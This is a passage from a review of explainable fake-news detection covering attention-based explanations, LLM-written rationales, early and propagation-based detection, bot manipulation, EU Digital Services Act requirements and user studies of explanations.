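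Even a faithful highlight would be a poor reason if the highlighted trait has little to do with truth. Vosoughi and colleagues found that accounts spreading false stories were newer and less often verified than those spreading true ones, but the two groups overlapped heavily on these traits, and few accounts in either were verified. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99 per cent of accounts sharing false stories and 98 per cent of those sharing true ones were unverified. Learning that an account is unverified would then multiply the odds that its story is false by only about 1.01. The meaning of the verified badge also changed in 2022, when Twitter began selling it with a subscription, years after people posted the tweets in these collections.

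In *Explainable Rumor Detection Using Inter and Intra-Feature Attention Networks*, Chen, Wang and Subbalakshmi (2020) tested how well account traits alone could classify rumours. They trained an attention network on seven traits, including followers, account age and verification, for the original poster and everyone who replied. The network labelled PHEME rumours as true, false or unverified with 53.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 51.1 per cent for always answering "true". F1 rose more, from 0.226 to 0.430, because the network could sometimes recognise the two less common labels. A network that used only the text of the posts reached 55.9 per cent accuracy, and one that combined the text, hand-built language features and account traits reached 55.1 per cent, so account traits brought no visible gain.

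Distance from the original poster is the oddest trait on the list, because false stories are usually said to travel further from that poster. The measured distance also depends on how the cascade is reconstructed.

Picking out accounts also raises an ethical problem. Lu and Li suggest that platforms or government agencies might want to know which suspicious users support fake news. The attention weights would show only which accounts the network weighted most heavily, not whether their owners had done anything wrong. A resident of Eastmere who opened an account last week to follow the reservoir dispute could be listed because the account is new and unverified, has a short self-description and is one step from the post. The network would also list suspects for a true story it wrongly labelled fake.

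### The dispute over attention

In 2019, the year dEFEND appeared, two papers disagreed about whether attention weights explain anything. Jain and Wallace, in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a model's output, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the output. They tested recurrent networks with attention on tasks such as classifying film reviews, news articles and hospital notes, and found that neither was generally true.

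To test agreement, they compared the ranking of words by attention with the ranking by gradient, which measures how much the output responds to a small change in each word. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. To test the second expectation, they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the output nearly unchanged. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised words such as "was", but the network's output was 0.01 both times.

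Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first result but disputed the second. They objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each text, from outside the network, without showing that any trained network would produce them. They also argued that an explanation need not be the only possible one. They proposed first checking whether the network needs attention at all, by fixing every attention weight at the same value and retraining, because attention that the network doesn't need can't explain its output.

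| Task | τ with gradients, recurrent network | τ with gradients, simple network | F1, learned weights | F1, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| News, world or business | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Posts, baseball or hockey | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| Hospital notes, diabetes or not | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.775 | 0.706 |

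On the two topic tasks, equal weights did almost as well as the learned weights, so the learned weights could hardly explain the verdicts. Those weights did matter on the diabetes task.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained complete second networks to copy the first network's outputs while using different attention. They succeeded, though the new weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found. They then gave each set of weights to a much simpler network that reads words without their context. On film reviews, its F1 was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the second network's weights. The original weights had therefore captured something real about which words matter. But because a network with different attention could copy the outputs, Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that researchers should pause before treating attention as the one faithful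 explanation. They thought that asking people should settle whether attention can serve as a merely plausible explanation.

Later work has mostly weakened the case for attention. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions why anyone who wants faithful importance scores should prefer attention to methods designed to produce them, such as LIME or Integrated Gradients. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) considered only tasks where attention agrees with other measures and studied whether it increased people's trust and reliance. They still concluded that attention cannot be an explanation. According to a 2023 survey, *Explainability for Large Language Models*, the debate is unlikely to end soon.

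### What the dispute means for a ranked comment

Jain and Wallace left out networks like dEFEND, in which two texts attend to each other, so their results do not carry over directly. One of their findings favours dEFEND. Attention agreed much better with gradients in the simple network in the table, which handles each word separately. They suspect that recurrent networks do worse because each word's vector already contains information from the words around it. dEFEND's comment vectors do not contain information from other comments, so a weight on a comment at least refers to that comment. Its sentence vectors do contain information from other sentences, which makes the highlighted sentences less trustworthy than the highlighted comments.

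A weight still lacks a direction. dEFEND's final layer only multiplies and adds, so its output divides exactly into one part per sentence and one per comment:

log-odds of "fake" = *b* + Σᵢ *a*ᵢ(*u* · *s*ᵢ) + Σⱼ *a*ⱼ(*v* · *c*ⱼ)

The learned numbers *u* and *v* turn each vector into a single score, positive if the vector points to "fake" and negative if it points to "real". A comment contributes its weight multiplied by this score, but dEFEND ranks comments by weight alone. Suppose the Eastmere story had three comments, with these invented numbers.

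| Comment | Weight | Score towards "fake" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I always knew he was a crook" | 0.50 | −0.4 | −0.20 |
| "The land registry still lists the town as owner" | 0.25 | 2.0 | +0.50 |
| "Walk away" | 0.25 | 0.4 | +0.10 |

Together, the comments add 0.40 to the log-odds of "fake". The comment with the highest weight lowers the log-odds, and the one about the registry accounts for most of the increase. The table also shows how Jain and Wallace's alternative weights are possible, because putting all the weight on "Walk away" would also give 0.40. Ranking comments by contribution instead of weight would be an easy improvement. It would stop the system from offering a comment as a reason for a verdict that the comment counted against, though it would not be a complete account, because each comment also influences the weights of the others.

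Shu and colleagues did not run the equal-weights test either. One version of dEFEND without the affinity step was less accurate, but it still applied attention to the article and the comments separately. Two other versions used plain averages, but each also dropped either the article or the comments. It is therefore unknown how much of the 90.4 per cent accuracy depends on the weights shown in the explanation.

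### From conflicting reports to a written justification

More recent systems use a language model to write the reason. L-Defense, described in *Explainable Fake News Detection With Large Language Model* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), starts from unverified web reports found by searching for the claim's keywords, which the paper calls the wisdom of crowds. Like replies, these reports disagree with one another and are often wrong.

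A small network scores every sentence in the reports twice, for how strongly it suggests that the claim is false and that it is true, and keeps the top ten for each side. For each label, a language model then gets the claim, the label and its ten sentences, and must write a rationale for that label. A second small network takes the claim and both rationales and gives the verdict. The reader gets the rationale that matches the verdict, or both if the verdict is "half".

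This has an advantage over an explanation written after the verdict, since the classifier actually read the printed text. F1 on claims from the fact-checking site Snopes fell from 60.1 to 51.8 per cent when the classifier read the extracted sentences instead of the rationales. But the classifier also read the losing rationale, which the reader normally doesn't see.

The design assumes that the language model will produce better arguments for the correct side. Wang, Yang and colleagues tested this by having ChatGPT rate the soundness of the rationales from 1 to 5.

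| Actual label | Soundness, rationale for "false" | Soundness, rationale for "true" |
|---|---|---|
| False | 4.21 | 3.88 |
| Half true | 4.09 | 4.10 |
| True | 3.92 | 4.45 |

The case for the correct verdict scores higher on average, but a case for a false claim still scores 3.88. One false claim was that the US Supreme Court had ruled against Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, on impeachment. The model's case for "true" reads smoothly at each step. It starts from the fact that Pelosi had called a Supreme Court nominee illegitimate, infers that she disagreed with the court, and concludes that the court had ruled against her.

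The sentences selected from the reports also matter less than one would hope, since replacing them with random ones lowered F1 only from 60.1 to 56.4 per cent. The instructions allow the model to write a rationale that doesn't rely entirely on the sentences or mention which ones it used. A reader therefore can't tell which report a statement came from, or whether the model supplied it itself.

The system correctly called the Pelosi claim false, giving as its reason that none of the sentences mentioned such a ruling. It had written almost the same objection to a true story about lions eating a suspected poacher, but there the other rationale determined the verdict. For a half-true claim about Apple slowing down old iPhones, the objection did determine the verdict, so the reader would have received a wrong verdict and been told that no evidence supported the claim. When a search finds nothing,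 a system should present that as a fact about the search.

*A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extends the method in a system called G-Defense, which breaks a claim into smaller ones, records which depend on which, and writes the two competing rationales for each. The paper's example is a Chinese rumour that nuclear-contaminated water would make salt unsafe. Its smaller claims include that contamination significantly affects sea salt production and that all salt comes from the sea. A reader can see which part of the rumour fails, which is closer to what a fact-checker's article provides. However, the language model labels the smaller claims only after being told the overall verdict, so if the verdict is wrong, the labels are likely to be distorted to fit it.

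Two other systems use debates between language models and do not take people's replies as input. In *Debating Truth* (2025), two models argue opposite sides of a claim from retrieved evidence and a third gives the verdict. *Exploring Health Misinformation Detection with Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) uses a similar arrangement for health claims, with passages from articles as the evidence, and a judge model decides after each round whether it has enough to reach a verdict.

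*LLM-Enhanced Multiple Instance Learning for Joint Rumor and Stance Detection* (2025) works on replies. A language model such as ChatGPT receives each post with a note of its place in the conversation and explains the post's stance towards the claim. It then uses the posts and their stances to write explanations for the claim as a whole. For Eastmere, it could in principle report that most replies accept the sale and that one cites the registry. This is more useful than a list of weights because a stance shows whether a reply supports or disputes the claim, but the summary would still need to quote the reply about the registry so that readers could check it.

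### Why a rebuttal is different

The content of replies is the only part of a sharing record that can give a reason about the claim itself, since the rest describes the audience. The reply about the land registry would be just as strong whether one person or four hundred had posted it, from new accounts or old ones, because the evidence comes from the registry. It would also still hold on a different platform, topic or dataset, which the reasons discussed earlier often did not.

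Ding, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *PiercingEye*, list the kinds of comment that can serve as reasons for a verdict, including eyewitness accounts, expert opinions, statistics, widely accepted principles, facts about similar past events, and relevant pictures or videos. Most replies are none of these. Reactions such as "He's a crook" and "fake news!" may be very useful for prediction, but a reader learns nothing from them about the claim itself.

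The top comment in Shu and colleagues' Iran example is only partly right, although they write that it explains exactly why the story is fake. Congress does make the rules on naturalisation, but government agencies grant citizenship under those rules to hundreds of thousands of people a year, with no separate act for each. The comment raises a good question about the story but doesn't settle it. Because a rebuttal can be wrong, a system should present it as something to check, preferably with a link, and favour replies that cite a source over those that only sound certain.

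### When the crowd is wrong

Some false stories draw few or no rebuttals, as with one of the rumours after the Boston Marathon bombing. Attention handles this badly because its weights always add up to 1, so some comment always ranks highest. A system that displays the top five comments will do so even if none of them bears on the claim. dEFEND has no way to report that it found no useful comment.

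Even when a comment rebuts a false story, it may be isolated and easy to miss. Ding and colleagues describe a false story that the Omicron variant of COVID-19 had become more dangerous. Early on, most users supported it, but one infected person wrote that the symptoms were milder than a cold. Ding and colleagues argue that attention tends to miss such comments because it selects ones that share keywords with the story. Their system follows the comments as they arrive and uses their timing and sentiment to keep such clues from being overlooked. However, one patient's mild illness is weak evidence about a variant, since some patients would have written the same thing if the story had been true.

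Giving a model more opinions can make its verdicts worse. In the L-Defense experiments, ChatGPT's F1 on Snopes claims fell from 44.4 per cent when it received only the claim to 39.3 per cent when it also received all the reports. Wang, Yang and colleagues suggest that the mass of reports easily biases the model. Weighing the quality of the arguments instead of counting opinions is a sensible response, but it relies on a language model or small classifier to recognise quality.

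The hardest case is a true story with a convincing rebuttal. Suppose the mayor of Eastmere really did sell the reservoir, but the registry takes six weeks to record a sale. The reply "The land registry still lists the town as owner" would then be accurate and checkable but misleading. A detector that had learned to trust such replies would label the story fake and give this reply as its reason. Some people also post misleading replies on purpose, and *CogniDir* (2025) tries to keep detectors accurate when comments are malicious. If the reply about the reservoir is an honest mistake, the only protection is for somebody to ask the registry when it last updated its records.

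## Reasons given early, under manipulation and on other platforms

Reasons based on how a story spreads, such as a reply that cites the land registry, take time to appear because a story has no record of spread until people share it. A moderator who acts in the first minutes has little of this evidence, but waiting for more means acting after much of the audience has seen the story.

### Accuracy against hours of spread

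Monti and colleagues measured this trade-off for their graph neural network by cutting off each cascade after a set number of hours, from 0 to 24, and training a new model for each cut-off. When the network had all of a story's cascades, its AUC passed 90 per cent after about two hours and stopped improving after about 15. When it had only one cascade, its AUC stopped improving after about seven hours, but by then an average of 91 per cent of the cascade's tweets had appeared.

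The two-hour result is less impressive than it sounds. A classifier with an AUC of 90 per cent might, for example, catch 80 per cent of fake stories and also flag 17 per cent of true ones. Only about one story in six in these data was fake, so roughly half of the flagged stories would be true. Monti and colleagues also describe the zero-hour setting as the first tweet of each cascade, so the clock may start separately for each one. If so, a "two-hour" verdict on a story could use cascades that began days after the story appeared.

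Cascade size matters as well as time. Accuracy on single cascades rose with the minimum cascade size and levelled off at six tweets, so Monti and colleagues discarded anything smaller. This left 5,976 of their 158,951 cascades, or fewer than one in 25. The rest had no useful pattern of spread that could serve as a reason for a verdict.

Monti and colleagues also trained their network on older stories and tested it on newer ones. Performance on whole stories fell slightly after 180 days, and performance on single cascades fell by 4 per cent after 260 days. The test windows for whole stories averaged only 73 stories, perhaps a dozen of them fake, so the size of the decline on whole stories is uncertain. When Kim and colleagues tested detectors on FakeNewsNet's later stories, Monti and colleagues' network classified 84.8 per cent of the political stories correctly, compared with 84.2 per cent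 for BERT, which used only the text. The gap was much larger on celebrity stories, at 85.3 against 76.4 per cent.

### Text detectors while the record is short

The trade-off would matter less if a small part of the record were already more informative than the article. In *Ahead of the Spread*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave several detectors the first 10 or 30 per cent of each FakeNewsNet story's interactions. UPFD also uses the past posts of the people who shared the story, while BREAK uses only the article's text and images.

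| Detector | PolitiFact, first 10% | PolitiFact, first 30% | GossipCop, first 10% | GossipCop, first 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiGCN (spread) | 66.1% | 77.7% | 82.4% | 84.1% |
| UPFD (spread, text and past posts) | 86.0% | 88.6% | 82.4% | 86.7% |
| PSGT (spread) | 86.3% | 87.2% | 86.9% | 88.1% |
| BREAK (article only) | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.8% | 87.8% |

With 10 per cent of the interactions, no propagation detector beat BREAK. With 30 per cent, the best one beat it by about one percentage point on PolitiFact, which is one story in a test set of about 98, and by less on GossipCop. On these data, the sharing record adds little accuracy to an early verdict.

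The cut-offs are also easier to apply in an experiment than on a live platform, where nobody knows when a story has received 10 per cent of its interactions until it has stopped spreading. If the Eastmere post ends with 400 reposts, the first 10 per cent arrived within minutes, but the same share could take a year to arrive for a story that returns every few months.

### Reasons from a network that does not exist yet

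When only the early part of a story's spread is available, a detector can predict the rest. Silva, Han and colleagues (2021) took this approach in *Propagation2Vec*, a detector that applies attention to the accounts in a story's cascades and to the cascades themselves. In a design like this, an account with a weight of 0.2 in a cascade with a weight of 0.5 contributes a tenth of the story's summary. The detector then uses the part of the network available at an early deadline to reconstruct what the complete network would contribute. The researchers report state-of-the-art accuracy from early networks alone, and they use the attention weights to explain how the detector works in general.

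The dispute over whether attention explains anything applies here too, and the reconstruction adds another problem. Suppose that 60 accounts have reposted the Eastmere story after ten minutes, and that most past stories with a similar start went on to form long chains and turned out to be false. The reconstruction step would make the story's summary resemble those of long-chained stories, and the classifier would output "fake". The system could then highlight whichever of the 60 accounts has the highest attention weight. The account would be real, but a reader would not learn that the verdict depends on chains that have not formed.

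The prediction also contains no new evidence about Eastmere, because the program calculates it from the same 60 reposts and what it learned from earlier stories. An accurate explanation would be "stories that start like this have usually spread through long chains, and most such stories were false", with the number of past stories behind each half of the sentence. Researchers could measure how much the verdict depends on the prediction by replacing the predicted part with an average one and recording the change in the output. If a moderator removes the story because of its predicted spread, nobody can find out whether the prediction was right.

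Gu and colleagues take prediction further by simulating the whole spread before anybody has shared the story. Their system, AVOID, uses the language model DeepSeek-V3 to control a population of agents. Most agents imitate ordinary users, with personas drawn from real comments, and can comment on, forward, like or ignore a story. A few imitate influential users and can also check the claim with outside tools and post warnings. A graph neural network then takes the simulated cascade and the article as input. To save money, the system runs the simulation only when a simple text classifier has low confidence in its verdict.

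Without any real shares, AVOID correctly classified 90.8 per cent of the political stories and 89.3 per cent of the celebrity ones, which is better than any detector in the table. Its simulated cascades also resemble real ones on average. For political stories, the simulated cascades had an average depth of 4.5 and a structural virality of 2.9, compared with 4.2 and 2.8 for the real ones.

However, Gu and colleagues compared these averages only for each collection as a whole. They did not check whether simulated fake stories differ from simulated real ones in the way actual stories do. The accuracy could also come from other sources. The influential agents can look things up, and accuracy fell clearly without them. DeepSeek-V3 may also have been trained on the fact-checks, because Shu and colleagues had collected these stories by 2018. Either would improve the verdict without showing how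 false stories spread.

A simulated cascade is a worse source of reasons than a predicted one. The reason "Forty accounts passed this story along a chain" would describe accounts that do not exist, so a reader could not count them. If one of the agents found the registry entry while checking the claim, the program should show the entry itself.

### Who shares first

Another approach is to make better use of the first few shares. The detector in *HG-SL* (Sun, Rao and colleagues, 2023) uses only which accounts shared which stories, when, and at what position in a cascade. It ignores the story's text and the sharers' profiles.

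The most important part is a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join any number of accounts. Each story is a link joining everyone who shared it. In each round, the program gives each story the average of its sharers' numbers, then gives each account the average of its stories' numbers. Suppose accounts U1 and U2 shared one story, U2 and U3 shared another, and the accounts start at 1, 0 and 0. The stories get 0.5 and 0, and the accounts become 0.5, 0.25 and 0. U2's number has moved towards U1's because they shared a story. The real network keeps 64 numbers for each account and learns how to weight them, so accounts that often share the same stories end up with similar numbers.

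| What HG-SL receives | PolitiFact | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 shares | 77.4% | 93.3% |
| First 4 hours | 79.9% | 95.3% |
| Up to 200 shares | 90.1% | 98.0% |

Half the stories in each collection were fake, so guessing would score 50 per cent. For political stories, four hours of sharing data was little more useful than ten shares, because the average story had only 9.5 shares by then. Removing the hypergraph lowered accuracy with up to 200 shares by 11 percentage points on PolitiFact and two on GossipCop.

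HG-SL does not use profiles, but it must distinguish accounts to learn who shares stories with whom, so Sun and colleagues are only partly right to call it blind to user identity. A reason from HG-SL would be something like "seven of the first ten accounts to share this also shared stories that fact-checkers rated false". A reader could check that reason, and it would be available within minutes.

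Kim and colleagues found that early sharers are especially informative. They scored every user with at least three shares by the fraction of those shares that went to fake stories. Most scores were close to 0 or 1, meaning users tended to share mainly fake or mainly real stories. The pattern was stronger for shares made within 30 minutes of publication in the PolitiFact data, and within five minutes in the GossipCop data. They attribute this to confirmation bias, arguing that people with strong opinions react faster to news that suits them.

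HG-SL may do so well on GossipCop simply because ten shares would be enough to recognise the accounts that seem to post E! Online headlines routinely. Sun and colleagues also divided their stories at random, so the data on an account may include shares it made after the story being classified. Even where the pattern is real, the reason concerns who shares the story. If residents who once fell for a hoax about the water supply are the first to share a true report about the reservoir, their history would make HG-SL more likely to classify the report as fake.

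### Cheap accounts and expensive audiences

Researchers often argue that propagation features are hard to fake. Monti and colleagues write that individual users generally cannot control how news spreads, and that attacking their model would require manipulating the social network in ways that are difficult in practice. Sun and colleagues argue similarly for HG-SL that anyone who wants to deceive a model of behaviour must disturb a pattern involving many ordinary users, but neither group tested the argument.

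The number of accounts needed to manipulate a story's spread is a weaker barrier than it was in 2019. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* (2026) reports that X identified 200,000 Chinese bot accounts in August 2026, of which 200 had posted content against AI data centres. ChinaTechNews' *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026) summarises a New York Times report that groups linked to Iran, China and Israel had used AI agents to create accounts, write posts and coordinate activity with little human input. The Observatory on Social Media's *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* had described an AI-powered botnet some years earlier. Companies also sell reposts and followers to anyone who wants a post to look popular.

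Stan (2026), in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*, reports that a Clemson University researcher examined the bots X had blamed for opposition to data centres and found that most had no engagement at all. This supports part of the robustness argument, because an operator can control what its own accounts do but cannot easily make strangers respond. A feature such as "many people with no connection to one another passed this on" should therefore be harder to fake than the number of reposts or the delay before the first one.

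However, a bot's repost can affect a classifier even if nobody reads it, because it still enters the sharing record. Detectors that work early depend on very few entries, so fewer accounts are needed to change the reasons they give. HG-SL reaches 93 per cent accuracy on celebrity stories from the first ten shares, so the argument that a manipulator must disturb the behaviour of many ordinary users does not apply to a verdict given that early.

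People can also alter the record by deleting parts of it. *Fake News Detection Through Graph-based Neural Networks* (2023), a survey, notes that spreaders of fake news may delete comments on their posts as well as use bots. It adds that researchers' collection programs can miss parts of a story's spread because of privacy policies and platform restrictions. An incomplete network may therefore result from deliberate deletion or from these limits on collection, and the two can look the same.

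*CogniDir* defines an attack as adding comments to an unchanged article so that a correct verdict becomes wrong, whether a true story is flagged as fake or a fake one passes. The flagging of true stories deserves more attention in a system that gives reasons for its verdicts. If hostile accounts shared a true report about the reservoir in large numbers, a program could state that most of the accounts sharing it were new and had no followers. That explanation would accurately describe the accounts and how the model reached its verdict, yet it would help whoever wanted the report removed.

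One defence is to filter out bots before classifying, but language models make this harder because each message can look ordinary. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) therefore scores messages for signs of AI writing, then combines the scores across users, topics and time periods. The method recovered artificial campaigns planted in real data, and it found growing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity in posts about the 2024 US presidential election. Operators also adapt, and *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* (Montti, 2026) describes 24 hours of updates in which X showed how the spam changed as the company tried to block it.

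How much accuracy the propagation detectors described here lose under such manipulation is still largely unmeasured. A classifier trained on FakeNewsNet, where Shu and colleagues detected many automated accounts, has learned how bots behaved in the 2010s. Accounts run by language models may behave differently, so its score on the old test set is weak evidence of how well it would handle them.

### From one topic or platform to another

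A reason based on past stories also depends on new stories spreading in the same way. Sun and colleagues compared average measurements for the fake and real stories in their two collections. The figures for duration and delay are probably in hours.

| Average per story | PolitiFact, fake | PolitiFact, real | GossipCop, fake | GossipCop, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cascades | 79 | 63 | 26 | 61 |
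| Share of cascades with any repost | 17% | 19% | 15% | 4% |
| Duration of spread | 263 | 1,495 | 322 | 63 |
| Average delay before a repost | 33 | 490 | 138 | 22 |

Fake political stories spread for a shorter time and attracted faster reposts than real ones, while fake celebrity stories did the opposite. All the stories spread on Twitter, although Sun and colleagues describe the reversal as a difference between platforms. Topic, or the way each collection was built, was enough to change whether fast spread pointed to a fake story or a real one.

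Even within one collection, the results depend on which stories are chosen. The share of posts that anybody reposted, the strongest reason in the worked Eastmere example, was twice as high for fake political stories as for real ones in Shu and colleagues' larger selection. In Sun and colleagues' selection of 314 political stories, it was slightly lower for fake ones, but the difference was not significant. Fake celebrity stories had shorter lifespans than real ones in the larger selection but longer lifespans in Sun and colleagues' data.

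*Unsupervised Domain-agnostic Fake News Detection using Multi-modal Weak Signals* (2023) offers more encouraging evidence. It describes a program that turned the growth of each story's tweet count into a short list of numbers. The researchers trained it on articles about COVID-19 and then plotted stories from PolitiFact and GossipCop, and the pattern looked quite consistent. A plot is a weak test, though, and this one covers only a change of topic, on a single platform.

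Monti and colleagues conjectured that their model would work across languages and countries because it relies mainly on connections and spread, but they left testing this for later. The Facebook study of the 2020 election, in which misinformation travelled more slowly than other posts, is the closest thing to a test across platforms. Detectors perform well on Weibo, the Chinese microblogging site, but researchers usually train them on Weibo too, so those results leave open whether a reason learned on Twitter would hold there.

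X's new feed, paid badges and user-written notes have changed it enough to count as a different platform from the Twitter of the 2010s. Short-video apps differ even more, since a recommendation algorithm chooses most of what people watch. A video can reach millions without anybody reposting it, so "few people reposted this" would reflect the app's design. On Bluesky, reposts still matter and the data are open, but it has fewer users, and they may differ from Twitter's in ways that affect every average.

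Private messaging services have no public record from which outsiders could reconstruct a cascade. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that the company cannot read them, but it attaches a counter to forwarded messages and labels a message "Forwarded many times" once it is at least five forwards from its original sender. The counter is a propagation feature that needs neither the text nor the senders' names, and the label does not indicate whether the message is true.

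### What researchers can still collect

Testing which reasons carry over requires new cascades with checked labels. Twitter ended free access to its API in 2023, including the programme that had let academics search its archive. Researchers can pay, but at commercial rates most universities could not afford a collection the size of FakeNewsNet. This helps explain why Gu and colleagues, writing in 2026, still tested their system on stories that Shu and colleagues had collected by 2018.

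Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act offers another route to platform data. It requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give qualifying researchers access to data that are already public. It also lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request non-public data, under detailed rules that took effect in October 2025. In both cases the research must concern systemic risks in the EU, which can include disinformation. Enforcement has been slow. The European Commission fined X 120 million euros in December 2025, partly because the company had obstructed researchers' access to public data.

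The vetted route could be especially valuable for propagation reasons, because a platform's internal logs may record which post a person saw before reposting. Researchers could use these logs to test reconstruction methods that they now have to accept without checking. The law does not apply to Weibo, and Bluesky is too small for this part of it to apply. Private messages are also outside its scope.

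Vetted researchers have to keep personal data confidential, so they could confirm that a story passed through a long chain of accounts but could not name them. A resident of Eastmere who doubted the explanation would have to take the researchers' word for it.

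## Whether readers and moderators can use these reasons

Suppose a platform's program labels the Eastmere story "fake" and gives the reason "16% of posts carrying this story were reshared". In Shu and colleagues' data, 16% is the average for fake political stories, twice the average for real ones. Three people might have to act on this reason: a reader deciding whether to believe the story, a moderator or fact-checker deciding what to check, and a resident whose post the platform has restricted.

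### What each of them needs

Readers have a few seconds and want to know whether the claim is true. Without help, people tend to believe what they see. Tang and Millet (2026), in *Examining the influence of social media cues and platform perceptions*, showed real and fake posts to 271 people, who judged 60 per cent of the posts real. They were right about 77 per cent of the real posts but only 57 per cent of the fake ones. A good reason would make readers doubt false stories without making them doubt true ones. The 16 per cent figure can hardly do this for readers who don't know what share is normal.

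Moderators have a queue of posts and need to know where to look and when the program has made a mistake. Warren and colleagues note that fact-checkers are broadly sceptical of AI tools and doubt that they can handle the complexities of the work. Even a bad reason can help a moderator, however. In *Tell Me Why It's Fake*, Purificato, Shahania and De Luca (2022) demonstrated an interface for fact-checkers and content managers on a BBC article about the war in Ukraine, which their unfinished text-based detector labelled fake with 78 per cent confidence. The interface highlighted a sentence calling events in Ukraine terrible, because it resembled a sentence from a known source of fake news. A moderator could see that this was a poor reason and overrule the verdict. An ordinary reader, who can't overrule the verdict, might only notice that the program had called a BBC article fake.

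The resident needs to know which rule the post broke and how to contest the decision.

### What the law requires

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers the resident's case. It applies when a service that hosts users' content removes or demotes a post, cuts off payments, or suspends an account, because the content is illegal or breaks the service's terms. A warning label that leaves the post's visibility unchanged probably falls outside it. The service must send the user a statement of reasons containing:

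- the restriction, with its territory and duration where relevant
- the facts and circumstances behind the decision, including whether it followed a complaint or the service's own investigation
- any use of automated means to find the content or make the decision
- the law or the term of service that the content breaches, and an explanation of why
- the ways to contest the decision, such as an internal complaint, an out-of-court body or a court

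The statement must also be as precise and specific as the circumstances reasonably allow, so that the user can use these remedies effectively.

"16% of posts carrying this story were reshared" supplies one fact and little else on the list. False news is often legal, so a platform would usually have to rely on its own terms, and being reshared does not make a post break a rule against false information. The sentence also describes other people's posts. Even if the resident proved that the true figure was 9%, that would not show who owns the reservoir.

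A better statement would be: "We have stopped recommending your post of 3 March in the EU for 30 days. It says the mayor has sold the reservoir, but the land registry listed the town as owner on 4 March. This breaks our rule against false claims about public services. A program selected your post for review, partly because of how the story was spreading, and a member of staff made the decision." It would then explain how to appeal. This statement mentions the spread only to explain how the platform found the post. The Act does not let platforms decide complaints by automated means alone (small companies are exempt), and the registry entry gives the person reviewing the appeal something to check.

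### Whether explanations make people more accurate

Researchers have run several controlled experiments on explanations of fake-news verdicts, mostly with crowd workers. In *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection*, Mohseni, Yang and colleagues (2020) analysed results from 201 people who went through a queue of headlines, half of them fake, and shared twelve they believed. Some had no help, some could see an AI assistant's verdict, and others could also see a heatmap of influential words, charts of how much each related article and its source counted towards the verdict, or both. The assistant was right 75 per cent of the time in each group that had it.

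Of the stories people shared without help, 68 per cent were true, compared with 75 per cent when they had the assistant and all the explanations. The explanations did not significantly improve on the verdict alone. A person who ignored them and shared whatever the assistant called true would also have reached about 75 per cent.

The explanations did affect trust. People who saw only the verdict estimated the assistant's accuracy at 53 per cent on average, compared with 59 per cent for those who saw the charts and 46 per cent for those who saw the heatmap. The heatmap group agreed with the assistant about half the time, and the other groups about 70 per cent of the time. Mohseni and colleagues conclude that the explanations helped people avoid overtrust, because participants lost confidence when they found that the assistant relied on keywords. But every group underestimated the assistant's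 accuracy, so the heatmap moved people's estimates further from the truth. The distrust might still be wise outside the experiment, where keyword-based classifiers often fail on new publishers. Readers told that a verdict depends on resharing could reasonably lose confidence too.

Linder and colleagues (2021), in *How level of explanation detail affects human performance in interpretable intelligent systems*, varied how much information people received about an AI system that assessed news statements. People who received more information understood the system better, but needed more time and attention to make sense of it.

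*Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (Epstein, Foppiani and colleagues, 2021) measured sharing instead of belief. The study asked 1,473 Americans to rate from 1 to 6 how likely they were to share each of 20 headlines. One group saw no labels, a second saw warnings on the false headlines, and a third saw warnings that also explained how the labelling system combined an algorithm with ratings from ordinary people. The explanation was global, meaning it was the same under every false headline.

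Without labels, people rated true headlines 0.27 points more shareable than false ones. Plain labels widened this gap by 0.14 points and labels with explanations widened it by 0.22, but the difference between the two kinds of label could easily have been due to chance. Explanations did not raise trust in the labels either. The labels were always correct, so the experiment could not test whether an explanation helps people notice a wrong label. Some participants didn't notice the labels, even though they were paid to take the survey.

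*Reliability Matters* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments in which a total of 2,692 people judged 24 news items about COVID-19. Everyone saw a warning on the fake items, and some also saw a bar chart that scored the item's content, source and user comments. People rated fake news as less accurate when the chart measured falsity instead of credibility, so the wording mattered as well as the information. They also trusted the warning more when it came without an explanation. The charts could make people suspect that the system was missing other fake stories.

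Gains were larger when Gong and colleagues gave people explanations without a verdict. In their first study, 213 people judged eight claims about COVID-19, with explanations written by the language model GPT-4o.

| Explanation shown | Correct judgments | Usefulness rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | |
| Content only | 73% | 4.4 |
| Social only | 71% | 4.6 |
| Both, in agreement | 85% | 5.7 |
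| Both, in conflict | 61% | 4.8 |

People found conflicting explanations more useful than a single explanation, but judged fewer claims correctly with them. In a second study, with 231 people and both COVID-19 and political claims, conflicting explanations lowered accuracy to between 22 and 35 per cent, compared with 48 per cent (COVID-19) and 56 per cent (politics) for people who saw no explanation.

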